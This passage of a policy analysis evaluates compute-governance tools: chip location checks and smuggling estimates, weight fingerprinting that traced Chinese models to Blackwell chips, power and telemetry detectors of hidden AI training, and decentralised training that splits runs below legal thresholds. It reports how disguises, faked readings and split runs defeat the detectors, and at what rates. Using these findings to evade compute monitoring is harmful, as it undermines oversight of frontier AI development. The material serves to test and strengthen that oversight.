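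This kind of simulation can test whether a conclusion depends on a particular guess. If signal delay performs better whether smuggling is rare or common, the government can choose between the two methods without knowing how much smuggling there is. But the modeller has to supply an estimate of how well each method detects a diverted chip, because the simulation cannot discover it. If the scenarios all underestimate smugglers, running ten million of them won't correct the error. The simulation also cannot show how many of the detected chips investigators would have found in time from a tip.

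A method can find more chips per dollar but fewer in total. If signal checks found 2,000 diverted chips for $1 million and inspections found 6,000 for $30 million, signal checks would find ten times as many per dollar but only a third as many overall. The EDPS checklist leaves cost to the final balancing stage, so CSET's result would matter mainly there. The cheaper method may also be less intrusive, since a signal check reveals roughly where a chip is, while an inspection requires someone to walk through the building.

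### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own tracking

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make some form of location check mandatory. According to CSIS, the bill covers the most powerful AI chips and would require "chip security mechanisms" before export, which could include regular check-ins with a server. The Heritage Foundation notes that physical checks would also qualify and that companies could choose their method.

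The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* reported in October that senators had added a companion version to the annual defence bill, but Congress had not yet enacted it.

Supporters of location checks have better evidence that chips are being smuggled than that the checks would catch them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips smuggled in three months of 2025. That supports the claim that existing enforcement is not enough, but it doesn't show how many of those chips a location check would have exposed. The evidence on that question is so far limited to engineering arguments and CSET's simulation, which show only that the checks could work.

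Nvidia has started to gather practical experience without waiting for the law. Its Fleet Intelligence software, released in May 2026, reports the use, temperature, power consumption and faults of the chips in a data centre, and estimates their location from signal delay and other data. In early November, Nvidia made the software a condition of official partner status for new cloud companies in Southeast Asia. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States.

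EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system covers more than 100,000 processors, fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone had imported. The new requirement should raise the number, but coverage does not measure the share of diverted chips that the system would detect, and a company that diverts chips can leave them off the system. In that case, the software would help only if someone compared the chips the company had registered with the chips it had bought.

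Much also depends on who sees the results. According to *Nvidia закручивает гайки* (2026), a report published on the Russian technology site ixbt.com before the wider requirement, the system does not automatically send chip locations to Nvidia. If that is still true, a cloud company that was smuggling chips would be the first, and perhaps the only one, to see the warning. Nvidia or the US government could make the system much more useful as a test by publishing how many registered chips stop reporting each month, how many alerts lead to an inspection, and how many inspections find diverted chips.

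Any such figures would need a comparison with milder measures. Reporters found the gap in Megaspeed's stock without continuous tracking of every chip, by comparing import records with Nvidia's count of the machines at Megaspeed's sites. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes a certification programme for distributors, approved logistics companies and digital shipping documents. These measures would place duties on the companies that handle a shipment and would collect no data about the chips once they were running. They would probably miss a buyer who resold chips after a lawful delivery, which is the case where a location check has the strongest claim to be necessary.

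### Objections from Nvidia and Beijing

Nvidia says publicly that its chips should contain no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and it has not endorsed the Act. Its main concern is that foreign customers will stop trusting American hardware, and China's government has already given it some reason to worry. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the Chinese cyber regulator summoned Nvidia in the summer of 2025 over claims that its H20 chip could report its location and be shut down remotely.

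Nvidia answers that its processors have no remote off switch or built-in physical tracker, and that Fleet Intelligence is customer-installed software that only reads data. This is a fair reply about the existing product, but customers could not remove a compulsory system without breaking a rule, and they would have to trust that later versions did no more than the first.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the text it quotes says only that the bill may not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's working, such as a kill switch or a geographical lock. It does not forbid kill switches. A foreign buyer who feared a remote shutdown would want a clear ban, and Congress could write one without making location checks less effective.

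Tech Policy Press objects that tracking chips in real time is not feasible on a large scale. The IAPS cost estimate and Nvidia's 100,000 processors weaken the claim that the technology is too difficult, at least for periodic checks on cooperative owners. Neither addresses the harder part of the objection, that somebody must investigate the alerts in countries where US officials have no authority. CSIS similarly questions whether technical controls can replace enforcement by institutions.

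The loss of trust could also make the checks less effective. If lawful buyers avoided them by buying from other suppliers, the scheme would cover fewer of the chips that mattered, and American companies would lose sales. Nobody has yet measured how many buyers would do this. Nvidia's requirement may provide some evidence, since cloud companies can now decide whether access to its chips is worth the extra reporting.

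### What a model's weights reveal about its chips

In November 2026, Unemployment Labs, a non-profit research group led by former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, published a new kind of evidence that needed no shipping records or informants. Its paper, *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, found signs of Blackwell chips, Nvidia's successors to the H100's Hopper generation, in six models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. The United States requires a licence to export these chips to China, and nobody has reported one.

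The method relies on how a model's weights are set before training. Developers first fill them with numbers that look random but come from a formula, which always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, or seed. The chip's cores share the work of writing these numbers into memory, so the same seed leaves them in a different order on chips with different numbers of cores. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* gives 132 cores for Hopper chips and 148 or 152 for the Blackwell versions. Training changes most of the weights, but traces of the original pattern survive in some.

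DePue's group tried about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and layouts. With that many attempts, chance alone would produce a best match about 8 standard deviations above the background noise. The strongest matches for the six models were 49 to 1,385 standard deviations above it, which rules out chance for practical purposes.

The group also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right every time. By the rule of three, the error rate could still be as high as about 12 per cent, so the agreement with tests on physical chips is important extra evidence. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports that a Blackwell chip reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of weights from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 445 of them exactly, while an H100 could not reproduce them.

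Independent checking has begun but is incomplete. DePue published code and said that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had confirmed the results, but he did not name the researchers. According to Soha, the public files in mid-November lacked two of the six models, and no outside group had repeated all the tests on physical chips.

Even if every match is correct, the evidence concerns only the chip that generated the initial weights. The developers could have then moved the training to other hardware, though they would have had little reason to. The group says that the weights do not establish where the chips were, how the companies got access to them or whether anyone broke the law.

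Renting chips abroad is a realistic explanation. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* describes offshore data centres as a popular way for Chinese companies to get computing power, and Tom's Hardware found no law against renting Blackwell chips abroad when the models appeared. Unemployment Labs cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that about 36,000 Blackwell chips were being installed in Malaysia for the Chinese company ByteDance. The weights of a model trained there would look just like those of a model trained on smuggled chips in Shanghai.

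DePue's results are therefore best used as a list of cases to investigate. An agency could check whether licences and rental contracts account for the computing power behind each of the six models. If they accounted for four, the agency could investigate the other two and ask why its location data had not flagged them. The list will always be incomplete, because the method works only on models with public weights. The method also cannot distinguish a smuggled H100 from the H800, an earlier version that Nvidia sold lawfully in China, or from an H200, which the United States now licenses. Epoch AI estimates that about 83 per cent of the chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s or H200s.

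The analysis also suggests how few chips a developer needs. Unemployment Labs estimates that each training run used roughly 500 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months, and its best estimates for five of the models total 6,600 to 9,250 chips. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* reports that the researchers are not confident in these numbers, which rest on assumptions about how efficiently and for how long the chips ran.

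If the estimates are even roughly right, location checks would have to meet a high standard. Epoch AI's median for 2025 includes about 140,000 smuggled Blackwells. If checks and inspections had stopped 90 per cent of them, the remaining 14,000 would still have been enough for all five training runs at the same time, so that detection rate would not in itself have prevented any of these models. The companies would have had far fewer chips for experiments and for serving customers, which might have slowed them down.

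### Smuggled, licensed and rented chips

China may now be getting more chips lawfully than through smuggling. The US government reportedly licensed nearly 900,000 chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, almost twice Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 chips smuggled over two years. If location checks had halved smuggling over those two years, they would have kept out about 233,000 chips, roughly a quarter of the number licensed in six months.

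Much of the licensed supply may not have replaced smuggled chips yet, however, because China's government was holding it back. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting to go to the mainland. The government had let some in, and several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each, but it had not approved large-scale imports.

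Rented chips may matter even more. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that foreign cloud services supply 40 per cent of China's AI computing power. Epoch AI's figures imply that lawful imports and domestic production supply about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, in addition to the 660,000 from smuggling. If rented chips provide the other 40 per cent, the total is about 3.1 million, and smuggling accounts for around 21 per cent. This is a rough calculation because the two estimates have different dates and methods, but it suggests that a perfect location check would have affected about a fifth of the computing power that China's companies use.

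The case for location checks is stronger for the newest chips. The licensed H200 belongs to the older Hopper generation, while about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which Chinese companies could not lawfully import. A government that wants to keep Blackwells away from Chinese developers can't dismiss smuggling as a small part of the total.

Rental, which the November 2026 export rule now restricts, would still be a problem. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at CSET, told Fernholz that it made no sense to deny Chinese companies chips at home and then let them do whatever they wanted in Malaysia. A location check would not have caught those companies, because a rented chip in Malaysia is where its owner says it is.

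## How well monitoring detects hidden training

Even if every rented chip passes its location check, a customer could tell the cloud company that the chips are for answering users' requests and then train a large model on them. Workload monitoring could catch this by classifying each job from measurements. In 2026 several teams tested such classification against opponents trying to hide their training.

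### Why training leaves a physical trace

When a finished model answers a request, a process called inference, the chips run its calculations from input to output. Training adds two steps. The chips work backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward calculation, and then they write the new values to memory. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) conclude in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that training uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text. A developer can spread this energy use over a longer period but cannot avoid it.

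In a large training run, thousands of chips take these steps together. They calculate, exchange results and wait for the slowest chip before starting again, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing these swings, large clusters can cut their power use by 80 to 95 per cent in a fraction of a second, and do so every few seconds. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues, 2026) describes swings of tens of megawatts that repeat every 1 to 20 seconds. Inference causes smaller swings because fewer servers work in step.

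A meter can record this rhythm without reading the training data or the model's weights. Changes over time are more informative than any single reading. When Rahman and Tajdari looked only at how much arithmetic a job does for each byte it moves from memory, 35 per cent of 286 non-training jobs fell within the range for training.

Very detailed measurements could still be intrusive. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. They note that other researchers have used physical signals to recover models' design and weights, and even to reconstruct users' text. But their detector did nearly as well with 256 times fewer readings. This counts against the faster probe at the necessity stage, because a slower one would detect almost as much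 and probably expose less.

### Tests on individual machines

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, in machines ranging from a laptop to servers with eight data-centre chips. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Once a second, the researchers read nine counters built into each chip, including those for power, temperature and memory use. They trained a classifier on some of the runs and tested it on the others.

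The classifier classified 30 seconds of readings at a time and was right in 98.2 per cent of cases. It detected 98.9 per cent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the other work. The training runs to be detected included 421 disguised ones, but the classifier had usually been trained on other runs with the same disguise.

To test the classifier on unfamiliar tactics, Rahman and Tajdari acted as both evader and monitor over five rounds, devising new disguises in each round and then retraining the classifier to catch them. This produced 20 families of disguise. They tested the classifier on each family after training it only on the others, and it caught 92 per cent on average. In the final round, the evader could study the classifier's inner workings, and detection averaged 87 per cent for one family of disguises and 43 per cent for the other.

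Even these lower figures are probably too favourable to the monitor, because the researchers had already retrained the classifier on related tactics from the same round. Some disguises escaped detection up to 94 per cent of the time when tested against the version of the classifier that the evader had studied. After retraining on a particular disguise, the classifier caught it every time, but a regulator could do this retraining only after discovering that someone had used the disguise.

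Detection was better when several chips worked together. On servers with up to eight chips, the classifier caught at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training, even when it had not been trained on the tactic used. Chips that share a training run have to exchange data, which gives the classifier more signs of training to detect.

All these figures assume that the counter readings are genuine. The owner's software reads the counters, and Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the owner could invent readings or replay old ones. Their external probe avoids this problem because it would belong to the inspector. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of job, and their detector distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were new to it.

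Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four disguises, again testing the detector on each one without having trained it on that disguise. It caught at least 99 per cent of the hidden training under three of them and 48 to 88 per cent under the fourth. An extra rule raised detection under the fourth to at least 98 per cent, but they had designed the rule for that disguise, so the result doesn't show how the detector would handle a new one. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. The disguise that was hardest to detect was of the same kind in both studies, although one used the chip's own counters and the other an external probe, so the weakness is less likely to be specific to one detector.

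### A test on simulated data-centre power

Inspectors are unlikely to be allowed to put a probe on every chip in a commercial data centre. A single meter on the site's power supply would be easier to install and guard. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested whether such a meter would be enough to detect training. They had no power recordings from a real site, so they simulated some using a model from Ko and Zhu's study of power grid stability, *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025).

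Each simulated recording lasted five minutes. The main job was either training or inference, with some smaller training jobs in the background. The detector searched for a steady rhythm and could follow it if it gradually sped up or slowed down. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the detector found at least 96 per cent of the training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The meter had to take at least two readings a second, and detection fell to 33 per cent when it took only one.

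Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight kinds of concealment at a total of 46 settings, and the detector caught at least 95 per cent of runs in 43 of them. The strongest concealment they found hid the training in 73 per cent of the five-minute recordings. But a large training run lasts for weeks, so an inspector has many chances to notice it. When they combined a full day's evidence, they caught 87 per cent of 200 concealed runs, with the false-alarm rate set at 0.1 per cent per run. Watching for longer would not have caught all the rest, because the evidence did not build up over time in 25 of the 200 runs.

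This kind of concealment made the model learn less from each operation, though it didn't slow the chips down. In trials with a very small model, reaching the same result took 93 to 267 per cent more computing. The lower figure matters more because it comes from the version that hid the training best. If it held for large models, a run at the EU threshold that would occupy 10,000 H100s for 29 days would take 56 days. Few companies in a commercial race would accept that delay, but a government that wanted secrecy might. Kimpson and colleagues say it is an open question whether the largest models would need as much extra computing.

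### Checking chips against a declaration

These detectors all learn what training looks like, so an unanticipated disguise may defeat them. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded one H200 doing permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. On the test day, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, usually within a few seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

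This is a very good result for one chip, but the disguises were not designed to beat this monitor. False alarms would also be a problem at scale. At the same rate, a site with 100,000 chips, each with its own monitor, would produce about 11,000 an hour. The test is weak evidence of how often a busy chip would set off an alarm, because the chip was idle for all but half an hour of the 8.8 hours.

Kimpson also found that the monitor could fail while appearing to work perfectly to an inspector who looked only at the alarm log. The monitor learned what permitted work looked like from one set of recordings and used another to set how unusual a signal had to be to raise an alarm. When the first set left out a kind of permitted work that the second contained, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms.

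Kimpson writes that "a quiet monitor is no evidence of a working one". A simple check would have exposed this fault. When Kimpson tested both versions of the monitor on ordinary training, the working one flagged all of it and the faulty one flagged 0.17 per cent. An agency that reported a year without violations would therefore also need to report how its monitors performed on planted test cases.

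### Why most flags could be wrong

Detection rates above 95 per cent sound reassuring, but their practical value depends on how rare hidden training is. Suppose that cloud customers declare 10,000 workloads as something other than training, and that 10 of these are in fact hidden training. A detector with detection rate d and false-alarm rate f will correctly flag 10 × d workloads and wrongly flag 9,990 × f. The share of flags that are right is therefore

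10d / (10d + 9,990f).

The table applies this formula to the main results from the two studies.

| Test | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Hidden training flagged | Lawful workloads flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, all runs | 98.9% | 3.06% | 9.9 | 306 | 3% |
| Kimpson and colleagues, five minutes, no concealment | 96% | 1% | 9.6 | 100 | 9% |
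| Kimpson and colleagues, one day, strongest concealment | 87% | 0.1% | 8.7 | 10 | 47% |

Rahman and Tajdari report that about 97 per cent of their classifier's flags were correct. In this example the figure is only 3 per cent, because one run in a thousand is training, compared with 62 per cent of the runs in their study. The detector with the lowest detection rate produces the most reliable flags because its false-alarm rate is much lower. An official assessing such a system should therefore examine the false-alarm rate as carefully as the detection rate.

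The 47 per cent figure is uncertain because it relies on a simulation in which 3 of 2,000 innocent runs set off a false alarm. That result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate between 0.05 and 0.44 per cent. About 64 per cent of flags would be correct at the lower rate and 17 per cent at the higher.

The period a false-alarm rate covers also matters. If the rate is 1 per cent per five-minute recording and errors are independent, a lawful workload has a 94 per cent chance of at least one false flag over the 288 recordings in a day. The 9 per cent in the table therefore applies only if the inspector looks at each workload once. An agency should state the false-alarm rate per customer over a month or a year to show how much a system would burden lawful users.

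A lawful customer that is wrongly flagged might have to explain its work to officials, hand over logs or wait while the cloud company investigates. Some customers would be wrongly flagged more often than others. According to Kimpson and colleagues, non-AI programs that repeat in a regular cycle can look like training, as can inference run in large batches. A laboratory with that kind of program could be flagged month after month despite doing nothing wrong.

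Wrong flags would also waste investigators' time. With the first detector in the table, they would have 316 flags to follow up. If each took two working days, they would spend about 630 working days to find ten hidden runs.

A second check on the flagged workloads would help. If it had the same error rates as the first detector and its mistakes were independent, about 10 hidden runs and 9 lawful workloads would remain flagged, so roughly half the flags would be right. Two power meters could make the same mistake about the same laboratory, so the second check should use a different kind of evidence, such as re-running a sample of the work that the customer declared. That would be more intrusive, but it would affect about 300 customers instead of 10,000.

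### What the experiments leave out

None of these experiments took place at a large working data centre. Rahman and Tajdari used up to eight chips at a time, Gargiulo and Kulp used one, and the data-centre study was a simulation. For comparison, *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta site with 83,000 chips in five buildings and a supply of 150 megawatts. The site had an uneven mix of hardware, and the power supplies in its racks consistently overstated their consumption. Nobody has published a test of whether a detector works under these conditions, though they might not hide the rhythm of training.

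The signal could also fade for lawful reasons. Krajacic and colleagues warn that large swings in demand can destabilise a power grid, and they want grid operators to be able to limit them. If a data centre installed batteries to smooth its demand, a meter outside the site might no longer detect the rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues suggest putting the meter between the batteries and the chips. That should restore the signal, but the inspector would need access further inside the building, so the monitoring would have to become more intrusive to remain as effective.

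Tampering is a more serious problem for the built-in counters than for external meters. Kimpson, Baker and Graham point out in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that the tamper-resistant systems needed to guarantee trustworthy readings do not exist yet. Readings from an inspector's own probe are harder to falsify, but Gargiulo and Kulp expect the probe would require physical access and probably officials on site continuously.

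No detector can find training at a site it doesn't monitor. Baker and colleagues treat the search for undeclared data centres as a separate task, which would rely on methods such as satellite images, inspections and information from suppliers. If half of hidden training took place at monitored sites, a detection rate of 87 per cent there would mean catching about 44 per cent overall. The true share might well be lower, because anyone who knew where the meters were would have reason to train elsewhere or split a run across several sites.

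Finally, most training is lawful, so detecting it helps only if the chip's user has declared some other use. If a company trains models openly, the regulator needs to know how much computing it used and whether a run crossed a threshold. Power readings are poor evidence of either, because the energy an operation uses varies with the kind of work and the chip's settings.

In their paper on covert compute, Kimpson and colleagues used measurements from Nvidia A100 chips to calculate how much hidden computation a power record could fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was 116 per cent of the machine's full capacity for its declared type of work. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others. If inspectors could re-run the declared work and impose other restrictions, the figure could fall to 5.9 per cent. At a site with 100,000 H100s, that would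 still be enough to complete a training run at the EU threshold in about 20 days.

### What would count as evidence of effectiveness

The experiments support the claim that workload monitoring could work, and the burdens of concealment they measured are important evidence for it. However, they have not yet shown that monitoring works against a determined operator. Baker and colleagues expect operators to be able to evade both built-in and external monitoring until research has progressed substantially. They call for pilot programmes and for tests in which outsiders try to defeat the systems.

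A convincing test needs an opponent with a reason to defeat the detector. In the published studies, the same researchers designed the disguises and the detectors, and they had little to gain from defeating their own detectors. An agency could instead pay an independent team for every training run it managed to hide. The team should know how the detector works, and the agency should fix the detector's settings before the team begins, so that the team can adapt to them. The team should also have to train a model to an agreed standard within a fixed computing budget, because otherwise it could get paid for a disguise that made the training useless.

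Tests should use tactics absent from the detector's training data, and the agency should report the worst result as well as the average. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier averaged 92 per cent on unseen disguises, including one family that it caught only 43 per cent of the time. An evader who discovered that tactic would have no reason to use any other. An independent reviewer could publish the detection rates without describing the tactics, to avoid helping evaders.

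The test should also take place at a realistic scale, with thousands of chips, several weeks of monitoring and the ordinary mix of paying customers. It should deliberately include lawful work that resembles training. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the false-alarm rate was below 0.1 per cent, an agency would have to monitor about 3,000 lawful workloads without a false alarm, according to the rule of three. Thousands of recordings from the same few customers would not be enough, because the same errors would tend to recur.

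To support a finding that power meters are necessary, the agency would have to test a less intrusive measure on the same cases, such as counting each customer's chip-hours. If the test included ten large hidden runs and the count flagged seven, power meters could reveal at most three more of them.

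## Training split across many sites

Having to install a monitor at every site has mattered little for the largest models, because developers have trained them in a few very large buildings. If developers could instead train them on many small groups of chips, officials would have to check far more sites and would see much less activity at each.

### Why large clusters were easy to watch

Chips that share a training run exchange updates several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. This requires extremely fast connections, so developers have put the chips close together. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a 671-billion-parameter model with the traditional method over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years.

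This engineering constraint made oversight easier. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the power demand of the largest training runs at well above 100 megawatts, enough for about 80,000 households. Satellites can see a site that uses that much power, and few companies can afford one.

In newer training methods, each site works alone for longer and then sends the others a much smaller update. Kryś and colleagues report that such methods often cut communication by a factor of as much as 500, which may make ordinary internet connections fast enough for this kind of training.

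Large companies already spread training runs over several of their own data centres, but those sites are easy to detect. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites that would average more than 800 megawatts each. Detection is much harder in what Kryś and colleagues call decentralised training, where many independent owners contribute hardware over the internet and no central organisation coordinates the work.

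### What Covenant-72B achieved

The leading example is a 2026 language model with 72 billion parameters. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues trained it over ordinary internet connections, in a run that anyone with suitable hardware could join (*Covenant-72B*, 2026). On average, about 17 participants contributed at a time, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. The organisers expected each to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. A participant with only eight would be far below the threshold of about 750 H100s in the November 2026 export rule.

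Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The model was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, so the run took around 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is 21 times as large. California's SB 53, which imposes transparency and incident-reporting duties on developers, applies above 10^26 FLOP, about 210 times the size of this run.

The model performed about as well as older models trained in the usual way. It scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 per cent for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. It did worse on several tests of common-sense reasoning. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled, and LLaMA-2 dates from 2023. The more important result for monitoring is that the chips spent about 94.5 per cent of their time computing, so the slow connections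 caused little delay.

Covenant-72B is good evidence that distributed training can work at this size, but it did not test whether anyone could hide such a run, and it provides no detection rate. Its organisers publicised it, and a public blockchain recorded the participants' identifiers. A regulator would also have known to question Covenant AI, the company that led the project.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that the hardware needed to evade a threshold in this way would cost about $31 million at 10^25 FLOP and $3.8 billion at 10^26. These figures are very uncertain because the model extrapolates far beyond any published run.

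### How soon such runs could reach the thresholds

Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised training runs had grown by a factor of about 600,000 since 2020, or roughly 20-fold a year. At the end of 2025 they were still about 1,000 times smaller than the largest conventional runs, which were growing about fivefold a year. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five years, or five and a half by Epoch AI's estimate.

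A regulator with a fixed threshold has less time than that, because a run can cross the threshold long before it matches the largest models. The table shows how long it would take runs to grow from the size of Covenant-72B at each rate.

| Threshold | Multiple of Covenant-72B | Growth of 20 times a year | Growth of 5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 10^25 FLOP | 21 | 1.0 years | 1.9 years |
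| California, 10^26 FLOP | 208 | 1.8 years | 3.3 years |

These projections extend a trend that may already have slowed. Lidin and colleagues call Covenant-72B the largest run of its kind, but Epoch AI's range for earlier runs extends to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than Covenant-72B used.

The main obstacle may be finding enough chips. Epoch AI compared training networks with Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins. At its peak, Folding@home had enough computing power to perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. This is twice the EU threshold but a fifth of California's. Kryś and colleagues caution that such totals do not translate directly to AI training. Splitting a run also wastes computing power. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that a run across 10,000 sites would need six times as many operations as a conventional run to produce an equally good model.

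Epoch AI concludes that decentralised training is unlikely to catch up with the largest conventional runs this decade. That is reassuring if the aim is to monitor the most capable models, but less so if the law applies to every model above 10^25 FLOP.

### Whether governments would have to monitor all computing

Some critics think computing power was never a sensible thing to control. In *It's just distributed computing*, Mueller describes what people call AI as a general function of distributed computing, which has existed in primitive forms since the 1950s. In *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), he says "AI" is not a useful name for something to govern. If he is right, controlling AI through hardware would require a government to control computing in general, which is unrealistic.

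Kryś and colleagues disagree, arguing that methods that need less communication change where developers can use chips but not how many they need. They conclude that companies with vast numbers of advanced chips will probably keep their lead and that export controls will still matter. The argument works well for the largest models, which need far more hardware than most people or companies own. It is weaker for low thresholds, which smaller groups of chips can reach.

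### Adding up work across cloud companies

A developer could also divide a training run among several cloud companies so that each sees only a job below the threshold. Seferis and Fist (2026) argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that regulators could detect this if the companies shared information. The companies would identify their customers and report large jobs to each other or to a central body. Someone could then add up each customer's computing use, check whether its jobs exchanged data, and send suspicious cases to an inspector.

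The argument is plausible, but Seferis and Fist reason about possible cases and did not measure a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. They prefer false alarms to missed training runs, and assume that unnecessary inspections would cost little because few companies can afford to train the largest models. But with low thresholds, many more customers would face inspections.

Their method also assumes that fewer than ten cloud companies can host the largest runs and that separate jobs exchange a noticeable amount of data. They concede that the method would fail if the jobs could train almost independently. The experiments they cite used models of up to 1 billion parameters on four servers, much smaller than Covenant-72B. Kryś and colleagues think developers could probably disguise the communication pattern. Ansari notes that workload classifiers become less accurate when training is spread across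 providers.

Sharing the records would also reduce customers' privacy. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), which sets out Egan and Heim's proposal, and *Governing Through the Cloud* both favour measurements that largely exist already, but telephone companies also held their own records before the NSA combined them. Seferis and Fist suggest replacing customers' names with identifiers, but someone would still have to know which identifiers belonged to the same customer to add up that customer's jobs. That person could see how much computing each large customer bought, from whom and when. If the records leaked, competitors might learn a company's plans from them.

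Asking cloud companies about one suspected customer at a time would be less intrusive, but if every job looked small, officials might have no reason to suspect anyone. In principle, they could use shared records to find training runs that such requests would miss. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board recognised the same advantage in bulk telephone records.

The scheme would need to cover only some customers. Suppose there are n cloud companies and the legal threshold is T. A customer whose total at each company is below T/n cannot reach T overall. If each company added up each customer's jobs, it would have to report only customers at or above T/n.

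| Number of cloud companies | Reporting level for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP | Equivalent use of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 chips for 29 days |
| 100 | 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 chips for 29 days |
| 1,000 | 10^23 FLOP | 100 chips for 29 days |

With ten companies, the scheme could leave out almost all customers, but with 1,000 it would have to include research groups and small businesses nowhere near the threshold. Mueller's objection therefore becomes stronger as training spreads to more sites, because the same coverage requires records about many more lawful users.

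### What finding one site would prove

Using more sites also gives investigators more chances to find one. If they have an independent 5 per cent chance of finding each site, the probability of finding at least one of n sites is 1 − 0.95^n. The table also shows the result for a 1 per cent chance.

| Number of sites | At least one found, 5% chance per site | At least one found, 1% chance per site |
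|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 30 | 79% | 26% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

This appears to make a large operation almost impossible to hide, but no one has measured the chance of finding a site, and the chances may not be independent from one site to the next. One organisation may choose similar buildings and take the same precautions at each, so that a search method works on many of its sites or on none.

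Suppose the investigators' method has a 10 per cent chance of working against a particular operation. If it works, they find each site with a probability of 50 per cent, and otherwise they find nothing. Each site still has a 5 per cent chance of discovery overall, but the chance of finding at least one of 100 sites is only 10 per cent, compared with 99 per cent if each site were discovered independently.

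Inspectors could avoid much of this problem by choosing sites at random from a complete register, because the operator's choices would not affect which sites they visited. They would still have to distinguish the operation's sites from lawful ones. If there were 10,000 lawful sites of similar size and 100 belonging to the operation, a random 5 per cent sample would contain about 505 sites, only about five of them part of the operation.

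Finding a site also does not prove that it is part of a larger training run. A small group of chips may be lawfully training a small model. To prove a violation, investigators would need to show that other sites were working on the same model and that the sites' combined computing exceeded the threshold. Rahman warns that a regulator might not be able to do this.

If only one discovery in ten led investigators to the rest of the operation, each site would have a 0.5 per cent chance of exposing it. Assuming these chances remained independent, the overall chance of exposure would fall from 99 per cent to 39 per cent for a hundred-site operation, and from 40 per cent to 5 per cent for a ten-site one. Closing the discovered site might not stop the training, since Covenant-72B's training continued as participants joined and left. An agency should therefore count the joint runs it proves and stops,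 and report the number of suspicious sites separately.

### Testing registries, inspections and whistleblower schemes

Rahman argues that chip registries, inspections and whistleblower schemes, together with ordinary intelligence work, could restore the ability to monitor distributed training. Baker and colleagues' plan for verifying international agreements includes a search for large, scattered collections of chips. Neither proposal has results from a working scheme.

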